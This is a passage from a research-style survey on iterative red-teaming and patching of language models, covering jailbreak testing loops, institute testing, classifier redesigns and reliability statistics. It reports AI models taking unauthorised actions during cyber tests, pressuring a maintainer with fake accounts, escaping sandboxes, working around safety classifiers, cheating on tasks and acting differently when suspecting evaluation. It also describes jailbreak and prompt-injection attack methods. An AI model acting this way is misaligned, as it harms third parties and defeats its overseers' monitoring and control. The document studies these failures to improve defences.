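The loop accepted one patch for Safin-1, two each for Qwen and Ministral, and three for DeepSeek. Zheng and colleagues report that all four runs ended because no further version passed the check.

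The models were then tested with X-Teaming, an attack method kept out of the loop. It plans several conversations about the same harmful goal and adapts them to the target's replies. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, with final rates of 17.0% for Qwen, 27.7% for Ministral, 37.7% for DeepSeek and 43.4% for Safin-1. For comparison, the rates for four leading models ranged from 56.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 84.9% for Claude Opus 5.

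The loop therefore stopped while many attacks still worked. The failures X-Teaming exposed probably existed before the first patch, because the same method succeeded even more often then.

Zheng and colleagues published no round-by-round benchmark results, but they described one round for Qwen in detail. In a short trial, the best recipe reduced the success rate of H-CoT attacks to 16%. The system then trained on four times as many examples, with a different mix of data, and the rate was 26%. This version had also lost six points in instruction following, so it failed the check. Reinforcement learning then reduced the rate to 4% after 20 steps, and that version passed. After 50 steps the rate was 8%. Using more examples or more training steps did not reliably give a better result, although with only 50 attacks the difference between 4% and 8% is two successes.

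The scoring may have understated how often all the models gave harmful responses. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A response rated 4 contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't fully carry out the request. A patch that turned complete harmful answers into partial ones would therefore have lowered the measured attack success rate, even though the responses were still harmful.

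#### Looking for faults that updates introduce

*Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, 2026) applies the same loop to a modified version of Safin-1. It stresses that the loop collects new attacks on every version of the model, so that the data can reveal weaknesses that earlier updates introduced. But the results appear to come from a single round, so they don't show whether this works over a series of patches.

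Before that round, the team moved knowledge about biological and cyber threats into separate parts of the network, gave the model some ordinary training and deleted those parts. They published results for the model at this intermediate stage, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the deletion and ordinary training from those of the safety round:

- On HarmBench, the attack success rate was 0.25% for Safin-1, 1.00% at the intermediate stage and 1.25% after the safety round. With 400 requests, this means one, four and five successes, so the safety round accounts for only one of the four extra failures.
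- The success rate of H-CoT attacks fell from 82% to 64% and then to 14%, so most of the improvement came from the safety round.
- Compliance with harmless requests rose from 88.4% to 95.2% and then fell to 86.8%. Comparing only the first and last models would suggest a loss of 1.6 points, but the safety round cost 8.4.

That last loss is much larger than the three points that Zheng and colleagues allow. The check may have missed the loss because its sample was smaller, or the team may have set a looser limit.

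Repeated updates may also bring back something an earlier patch removed. A standard unlearning method lowered Safin-1's score on questions about hazardous biology from 82.6% to 56.9%, but ordinary training then raised it to 81.7%. With the deletion method, the score rose only from 36.2% to 40.8% after the same training, and guessing would give 25%. For that test, the team put the deleted parts back before training and removed them again afterwards. When they trained the model without putting the parts back, the score rose to 64.0%.

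### Comparing the results

The table gives the main results. "Inside the loop" means attacks or prompts similar to those the researchers trained the model on. The last column shows whether they ran attacks from later rounds on an earlier version of the model.

| Study | Rounds | Inside the loop | Outside the loop, or with a new kind of attack | Later attacks run on an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
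| Dinan and colleagues | 3, then 1 with a new task | Attackers' score fell from 4.56 to 1.6 out of 5 | Score of 2.89 when attackers could use a conversation | Yes, in each later round |
| Wallace and colleagues | 20 | Fooling rate fell; 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data | No gain on two other datasets | No, but a separate group attacked an unchanged model |
| Ge and colleagues | 4 | Unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8% | Fell from 26.7% to 6.9% | No |
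| *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* | Several | 75% fewer harmful answers | Multi-turn role-play worked on a later model | Yes, but with no results by round |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 | Target became safer | Attacker's success on six models rose from 58.1% to 63.9% | No |
| *ARES* | 2 searches, 1 repair | Discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% | Unsafe answers fell from 25% to 5% | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1 to 3 | Average attack success fell from 33.4% to 1.0% | Fell from 86.0% to 31.5% | No |
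| *Safin-1.5* | Apparently 1 | Attack success fell from 2.1% to 1.2% | Fell from 64.8% to 32.1% | No |

Success rates usually fell sharply for attacks similar to the training data and tended to fall less for attacks from outside the loop. The respective reductions were 85% and 74% for Ge and colleagues, 93% and 80% for *ARES*, and 97% and 63% for Zheng and colleagues. The patches therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks too, but a developer who tested only with the loop's own attacks would overestimate the improvement.

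The gap doesn't appear on every outside test. Zheng and colleagues also kept HarmBench out of training, and the average attack success rate on it fell by 94%, almost as much as for attacks inside the loop. Unlike X-Teaming, which adapts to the target, HarmBench uses fixed requests.

Part of the gap for X-Teaming may also come from how Zheng and colleagues counted successes. X-Teaming can try up to ten plans for each harmful goal, and one success is enough. If each plan worked 18% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the ten would succeed for 86% of goals. To reduce that figure to 31%, a patch would have to cut each plan's success rate to about 3.7%. That is a 79% reduction per plan, but only about 63% when measured by goals.

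The mix of failures also changed. Later attacks used more negation in Dinan and colleagues' experiment and more complex sentences in Wallace and colleagues', and the failures that remained in *ARES* were more ambiguous. This change alone isn't evidence of masking, because when a patch removes the most common kind of failure, the other kinds make up a larger share of what is left, even if they are as common and as easy to find as before.

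Only Dinan and colleagues published a saved-model comparison for each later round. The teams that ran the automated loops could do the same with little extra work if they kept the earlier models and all the attacks, including the unsuccessful ones. Without that comparison, hidden failures, new failures and better attackers could each explain their results.

Other features of the experiments make it hard to apply the results to the largest models. *ARES* patched a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues' target models had about 7 billion. In all the automated loops, models judged most of the responses, and the human check by Ge and colleagues shows how much that can change the measured improvement. Of the teams that reported how many rounds they ran, only Wallace and colleagues, who did not study safety, ran more than four.

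## Repeated testing by AI companies and government institutes

AI companies also repeatedly patch and retest products that people use every day. Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do some of this testing on systems from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. In September 2025, both companies described what these tests had found.

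### OpenAI's loop with the UK institute

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a repeated process in which AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week until August. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can operate a computer, and the model GPT-5.

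AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful requests on a subject, whereas an ordinary jailbreak may work for only one. A universal jailbreak could therefore help someone through every stage of a long project.

AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. Some of the problems were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testers who examined only the model would not have found these problems, and safety training would not have fixed them.

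AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI expects that such flags would eventually get a real attacker banned.

OpenAI published no figures for individual rounds, so it is unclear whether discoveries became rarer over the summer. It also didn't report whether the later attacks would have worked on the prototype from May, so the fixes could have introduced some of the later vulnerabilities.

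#### Why testers had protections switched off

OpenAI gave AISI advantages that ordinary attackers don't have. The testers could use models with some guardrails removed, and they could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards, including the system that bans accounts.

Account bans can hide a weak filter from testers. If an attack takes 200 attempts to develop and each attempt has a 2% chance of getting the account banned, a tester with one account would complete the attack only about 2% of the time. The developer might then conclude that the filter was strong, even though the tester had barely been able to examine it. If the developer switches off bans during testing, the tester can finish the attack and the developer can repair the filter.

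These results overstate the danger from most outsiders, and OpenAI says that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without AISI's access. But bans work best against people who are still developing an attack, because someone who copies a finished one needs fewer attempts and may set off fewer flags. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the company pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

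Anthropic gave the two institutes similar access. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes test systems ranging from completely unprotected models to models with every safeguard. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They also received the classifiers' scores, so they could tell when an attack was getting closer to success. Scores were also useful in Alavi's experiments with image classifiers, where they revealed shortcuts that the final answers did not.

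### Two flaws that looked harmless

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent and found two conventional security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws because other security measures blocked access to them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a kind of prompt injection. The combined attack got past the security measures and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

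This is the clearest recorded case of a protection hiding a flaw. CAISI had already found both flaws, but the protections hid how serious they were. The flaws had not changed between CAISI's first assessment and its second. A new method of attack, rather than a patch, revealed their severity. The case also differs from one failure masking another, because here a working safeguard did the hiding.

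If CAISI had stopped after its first assessment, OpenAI might reasonably have given the flaws a low priority. If a later update had then relaxed one of the outer protections to make the agent more convenient, an attack that failed on the saved version would have worked on the new one. OpenAI would have blamed the update for creating the failure, when it had only exposed two old flaws. Developers can avoid this by fixing such flaws even when nobody knows how to exploit them.

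### Anthropic's redesigned classifiers

Anthropic protects its models with Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations for dangerous content, particularly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. According to Anthropic, the first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

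In over 3,000 hours of testing on an early version of the classifiers, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic later held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. The versions and the testers were different, so the two results don't show that the classifiers had become weaker.

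CAISI and AISI tested further versions before and after release. Anthropic individually patched some of the weaknesses they found, such as a way to mislead the classifiers with false annotations. But it responded to one universal jailbreak by restructuring the safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability.

#### Why a redesign can do more than a patch

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a redesign that followed further testing at Anthropic. The older system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Testers got around it in two broad ways, either by breaking a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent separately or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the request.

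Patching individual disguises would not have been enough. For example, if a user and the car assistant agree to call a car's ignition a "kettle", an explanation of how to start a kettle with a broken switch becomes an explanation of how to steal a car. The same text would be harmless if the user really had a broken kettle. A classifier that receives only the answer has to treat the two cases alike. Its developers can train it to block this answer, but it will then block kettle repairs too, and the next attacker can choose another word.

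Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request, so it can distinguish the thief from the person with the kettle. To make it, they gave their standard input classifier both sides of the conversation, without training it specially for this.

The weakness was a hidden failure in the original design, not a side effect of an earlier patch. Fixing it took longer than an ordinary patch. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust a classifier in one to ten days, but that new defences or architectural changes would take weeks to months.

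#### What the published figures show

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the older system. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a less demanding classifier in front of it, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic on to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content.

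Testers attacked each version to try to make it answer eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
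| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final system with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The rate more than halved after the first redesign, but the counts are small. If the first two versions had been equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have done at least this well about 25% of the time by chance. The case for the redesign is stronger if we combine the three later versions, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce so large a difference from the first version less than 5% of the time. The final version had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the two-stage version's rate, the average would have been 1.7, so the figures can't show that the final version is better.

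Other changes may have contributed to the improvement. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the old output classifier. It also protected a different version of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of version mattered much. They also changed the questions and the payments to testers before they tested the two-stage system.

The redesign avoided the usual cost in over-refusal. The first generation refused 0.38% of real traffic, and the final system refused 0.05%.

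None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unprotected model, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final version when Anthropic announced it. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

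### Comparing successive models

Companies test again when they release a new model. Comparing the new model with its predecessor shows the effect of safety training less clearly than comparing a patched model with its saved copy, because the new model may also have different training data and greater abilities.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting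 it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Old records can also contain undiscovered failures. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then examined a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found this incident because it searched more transcripts, not because a patch had exposed it.

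By November, Anthropic had reported that in controlled tests Mythos 5.2 escaped less often from sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

The improvement was uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which came out between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, reports less misaligned behaviour overall than in Mythos 5 but slightly more than in Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. An outside tester also saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files elsewhere.

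A company's next model does not always behave more safely. In September 2026, AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 also let suspicion of being tested influence its choices more often than three other recent Claude models did.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the model's system card. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each test conversation, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The judge found this in 32% of conversations with Opus 5, 35% with Mythos 5.1, 36% with Opus 5.5 and 43% with Mythos 5.2.

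These figures don't establish that suspicion caused the fall in sandbox escapes, because they don't show what the model would have done without it.

A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change greatly when it suspects it is being tested. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. The models included Claude Fable, which is the same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Starting the prompt with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results, which come from a single task, very tentative.

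#### Why a retest becomes harder to read

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *f* of runs when it suspects a test and in a share *g* when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of the runs, the measured failure rate is

af + (1 − a)g

Fable 5.2 misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects a test (*f*) and 34% of the time when it doesn't (*g*). If it suspects a test half the time, the measured rate is 20.5%. If an otherwise identical successor suspects a test 90% of the time, the measured rate is 9.7%. The measured rate falls by about half, but both models would misbehave 34% of the time in real use if neither suspected a test there.

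Running the same test on the saved old model shows that the old model fails more often, but not whether the new model behaves better or has only become better at recognising the test. A model can become better at recognising tests without any penalty on its written reasoning, unlike the concealment in Google's accidental training run.

Suspecting that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the July incident, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's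 reasoning suggests that it thought nothing was real.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this area, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by looking only at runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test, but there may be very few. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), includes the same finding. The model may not have believed it was being tested, and it may have behaved no differently. But at that rate, only about 20 out of 500 runs would be free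 of the thought. If the model misbehaved in 3% of those 20 runs, they would contain fewer than one failure on average.

A better approach is to change what the model believes and measure the effect, as Peralice did by adding a line to the prompt. If a model behaves the same with and without the line, its suspicions matter less. Cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about the size or even the direction of this effect in Mythos 5.2.

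Developers can also monitor models during real work. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled. These cases were fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. This rate includes only detected cases, and it isn't comparable with the cheating rates that Peralice measured, because most ordinary work gives a model little incentive to cheat.

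### What companies choose to publish

Most public information about the institutes' 2025 tests comes from the companies whose products they tested. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it had extensive access but refers readers to OpenAI and Anthropic for the findings. The companies can decide which vulnerabilities to describe and whether to give numbers.

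A full description of an attack could help people repeat it, which is a good reason to withhold some details. Anthropic cites this risk, along with company secrets, as a reason for removing material from its 2025 safeguards report. But outsiders can't check whether the missing material would change the report's conclusion.

Outside evaluators don't always control their own summaries either. METR (2026), which assesses AI models, drafted its summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card, and Anthropic could then review and edit it before METR approved the final version.

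Companies do publish unfavourable results. Anthropic disclosed the transcripts its search had missed, and after the incidents in cyber evaluations it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". AISI also publishes some findings, including those on GPT-6 Astra. Neither practice gives outsiders a complete series of results from the same tests run on every version.

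## Whether the loop converges and when to stop

The companies' published results are too incomplete to show whether patching eventually leaves no failures to fix. A simple model can show the conditions this would require, and decades of software testing provide some evidence on whether those conditions hold.

### If every patch works perfectly

Suppose that a model has *N* failures and that a random request from ordinary use triggers failure *i* with probability pᵢ. No request triggers two failures at once. Testers send *n* random requests, and the developers fix each failure as soon as it appears, without changing anything else. The residual risk is the probability that the next request meets a failure that testing has not found. Its expected value comes from three steps:

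1. Failure *i* escapes all *n* tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n.
2. If it escapes, it adds pᵢ to the residual risk, so its average contribution is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.
3. Adding up the contributions of all *N* failures gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.

Testers almost always find a common failure, and users almost never meet a very rare one. The failures that contribute most are in between, with a rate of 1/(n + 1). Even these contribute slightly less than 1/(en) each, where *e* is about 2.718, so the expected residual risk is always below

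N/(en)

With 100 failures and 10,000 tests, this limit is 0.37%, whatever the individual rates are. If all 100 failures are equally common, the results are:

| Rate of each failure | Total risk before testing | Chance that a failure escapes 10,000 tests | Expected residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 37% | 0.37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
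| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 0.01% |

In the last row, about 99 of the 100 failures remain, but users rarely encounter them. Failures can therefore become rare in ordinary use even if the loop never finds most of them. Progress also slows, because each halving of the limit takes as many new tests as all the earlier ones combined.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, derived the same limit for a program's failure rate after a period of use. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, showed that it also holds for a series of separate tests. Developers who use it need to estimate only the number of faults, not how often each one causes a failure. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less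 pessimistic limit for faults whose failure rates are log-normally distributed over many orders of magnitude.

For a language model, even the number of failures is hard to estimate. *N* is the number of separate patches a complete repair would take. If one patch stops the car assistant from putting working instructions into any kind of story, the story failure counts as one failure. If the patch blocks only the exact requests in its training data, *N* is as large as the number of harmful requests anyone could write, and the limit is useless.

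The tests must also resemble later use. In Bishop's example, a program has two branches of equal length. Testers run one branch 99% of the time, but users run both equally often. The limit on the failure rate then rises seventeenfold, because the testers rarely ran the other branch. Bishop suggests that a similar change may explain why a commercial switching device suddenly became less reliable after about a tenth of a year, possibly when it moved from field trials to full operation.

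Random mistakes by the judge do less damage than consistently missing one kind of unsafe answer. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) shows that if a fault causes *d* failures before someone corrects it, the limit becomes Nd/(en). A judge that misses half of all unsafe answers at random therefore doubles the limit, from 0.37% to 0.74%. If the judge never recognises a particular kind of unsafe answer, more testing won't remove that failure.

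#### Very low failure rates

For the most serious failures, even 0.01% may be far too high. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability people require of the most critical software is often near or beyond what anyone can demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the paper grew out of requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour (a billion hours is about 114,000 years).

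One of their formulas shows the difficulty. Suppose that a system has passed *T* tests without a failure and that, before testing, every failure rate seemed equally likely. The probability that it survives *t* more uses is then

T / (T + t)

After 10,000 failure-free tests, the system has only a 50% chance of completing another 10,000 uses without a failure. For a 99% chance of completing a million uses without a failure, it would need 99 million failure-free tests.

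A good reason to think that a failure is impossible can justify more confidence than extra tests. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if there was initially only a 10% chance that the program had a fault, the chance of surviving an equal period rises from 50% to at least 97.5%. An agent without access to the payment system can't approve a forged invoice, and confirming this doesn't take a large number of tests.

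### If patches create new failures

Now suppose that each patch creates *r* new failures on average and that these need patches too. Fixing the original *N* failures creates rN new ones, fixing those creates r²N, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total is

N(1 + r + r² + …) = N / (1 − r)

A developer who starts with 20 failures can expect to fix 40 altogether if *r* is 0.5, and 200 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total is unbounded.

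Small errors in *r* can therefore change the expected total a lot. If 20 patches have created 10 new failures, that suggests *r* is 0.5. But with so few cases, any value between about 0.24 and 0.92 is plausible, so the expected total could be from 26 to about 250.

The number of failures also doesn't measure how common they are. If every patch replaces one failure with two that are each a hundredth as common, *r* is 2 and a developer who wants to remove every failure will never finish. But each generation of patches reduces the total risk by 98%, so the loop still converges for ordinary users.

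Failures created by a patch also get less testing than the original ones. If the last patch comes after 9,900 of the 10,000 tests, only 100 tests remain to detect any failure it created. One such failure can add as much as 1/(100e), or 0.37%, to the expected residual risk, which equals the maximum for all 100 original failures combined.

There is little evidence on *r*. In open-source software, nearly 5% of security fixes harmed the program, and 7% didn't fully fix the vulnerability. If *r* were 0.05, a developer with 20 failures would need only about 21 patches. But a security fix usually changes a small part of the code, while safety training adjusts weights that the model uses for everything. Dinan and colleagues' comparison suggests that their patches created few new weaknesses in a small classifier. None of the teams that ran automated loops on language models published the comparison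 needed to calculate *r*.

### Do software flaws run out?

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied 7.5 years of vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. To see whether old flaws were running out, they counted only those already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

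The decline was slow. It took more than two and a half years to find half of the old flaws that came to light. By the end, people had found an estimated 68% of all the old flaws, which would leave about 40. That estimate came from the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data acceptably. Meanwhile, people found another 53 flaws that had entered the code during the study, through new features as well as fixes.

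Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had earlier been unable to rule out that people find flaws in software at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter think Rescorla's data didn't reliably record when each flaw entered the code. In their own study, reports could have declined because fewer or less skilled people were looking, and they had no measure of the effort spent looking.

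A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supported them. The team examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the web browser Firefox, both up to 2020, and concluded that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

Firefox's developers fixed far more security bugs once they had a better tester. They fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). AI models found roughly 345 of the 423. Most of those came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which worked in a system that let it write and run its own test cases. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20. Anthropic reports that the same model also found a 27-year-old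 vulnerability in OpenBSD. That vulnerability must have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

The falling numbers before 2026 therefore partly reflected how the testers searched. A low discovery rate can mean that few flaws remain, or that one search method has found most of what it can.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that Firefox's defects are finite and that developers will now be able to find them all. The AI model found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and people designed the browser in separate parts so that they could reason about each one. Mozilla adds that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

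So far, the flaws haven't run out. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), a different AI model had found 81 more by early November. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that many recent releases have contained more security fixes, but warn that published counts don't reliably measure security, partly because companies need not list flaws they find themselves. Mozilla has also begun listing some of its own finds individually rather than in groups.

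The argument from finiteness is weaker for language models because, unlike browsers, they have no parts that people can inspect and repair one at a time. Retraining a model can change its response to any request.

### Estimating the remaining risk

Good–Turing estimation doesn't require guessing *N*. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a version that counts only items of interest, which in safety testing would be failures.

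The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If testers send 2,000 random requests and see 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, that chance is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

The method works because the number of failures that appear exactly once can be used to estimate the risk from failures that haven't appeared. A failure with rate *p* appears exactly once in n + 1 tests with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)^n, which is that failure's contribution to the expected residual risk after *n* tests. Adding up these contributions gives the total expected residual risk, so it can be estimated from the count of failures that appear once, without knowing how many failures there are or how common each one is. *Forking* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the same identity.

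The estimate is still subject to chance. A count of 12 is compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21, so the residual risk could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the rates are, but for 2,000 tests it only places the true value within 11 percentage points of the estimate with 95% probability. Narrowing that to 0.6 points would take about 710,000 tests.

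If the testers see no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. A model that fails 0.15% of the time would pass 2,000 tests in a row about one time in twenty.

*STADS* (2018) avoids this problem in fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It counts every new path an input takes through the program, whether or not the program crashes. An undiscovered crash must lie on a path that no test has taken, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. In one example, this limit was 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing and 0.8 in a million after a day. For a language model, a developer could count kinds of response instead of paths, but the result would depend on how finely the developer sorted the responses.

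#### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good–Turing estimation assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same source. Red teams rarely work like this, because testers who find a failure usually try variations on it. Suppose they try ten variations on each of the 12 failures they have seen once, and at least one variation of each produces the same kind of failure again. Every kind of failure found so far has now appeared at least twice, so the estimate drops from 0.6% to zero, even though the model has not changed.

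A search that avoids repeating itself makes the estimate too high instead. If it finds 100 kinds of failure in 2,000 tests, each only once, the estimate is 5%, even if there are no more kinds to find. Many fuzzers also adapt. They keep inputs that did something new and modify them, so the pool their tests come from changes as they run.

Patching also changes what the tests measure, so a developer needs a fresh sample of random requests after the last patch and must leave follow-up attempts out of the count. A red team with several attack methods can calculate a separate estimate for each, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* does for its sources, and then use the method most likely to reveal something new.

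Recent papers on language models use the estimate for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies it to facts that appear only once in the training data. *Forking* uses it to predict how often a passage will continue in a way the model didn't see in training. The estimate correctly fell for passages that appeared more often, but it was too low overall. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) proposes a replacement for a related task, estimating the probability of each individual item. For that task, Good–Turing works best on rare items, and users have to choose a cutoff above which they use ordinary frequencies instead.

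### Forecasting failures before they happen

Good–Turing estimation uses only the failures that testers have seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also use near misses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger one.

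Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. For requests that are ten times rarer, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The method assumes that this pattern continues, as extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. The exponent should then be 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. So the worst of 100,000 requests should succeed about 1.7% of the time, although none of the 1,000 may have succeeded in testing. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values.

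Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to produce harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, forecasts of when the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct 75% of the time.

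Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds.

A developer could use such forecasts to notice that a patch is close to failing. But Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the original number of requests, with all requests drawn from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

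### Attackers and the worst case

A falling average failure rate does not limit what a determined attacker can do. Suppose a developer has patched 99 of 100 failures, and the last one occurs in one of every million ordinary requests. Ordinary users will almost never see a failure. But if the last one is triggered by a phrase that makes the model answer anything, an attacker who knows the phrase will still succeed every time.

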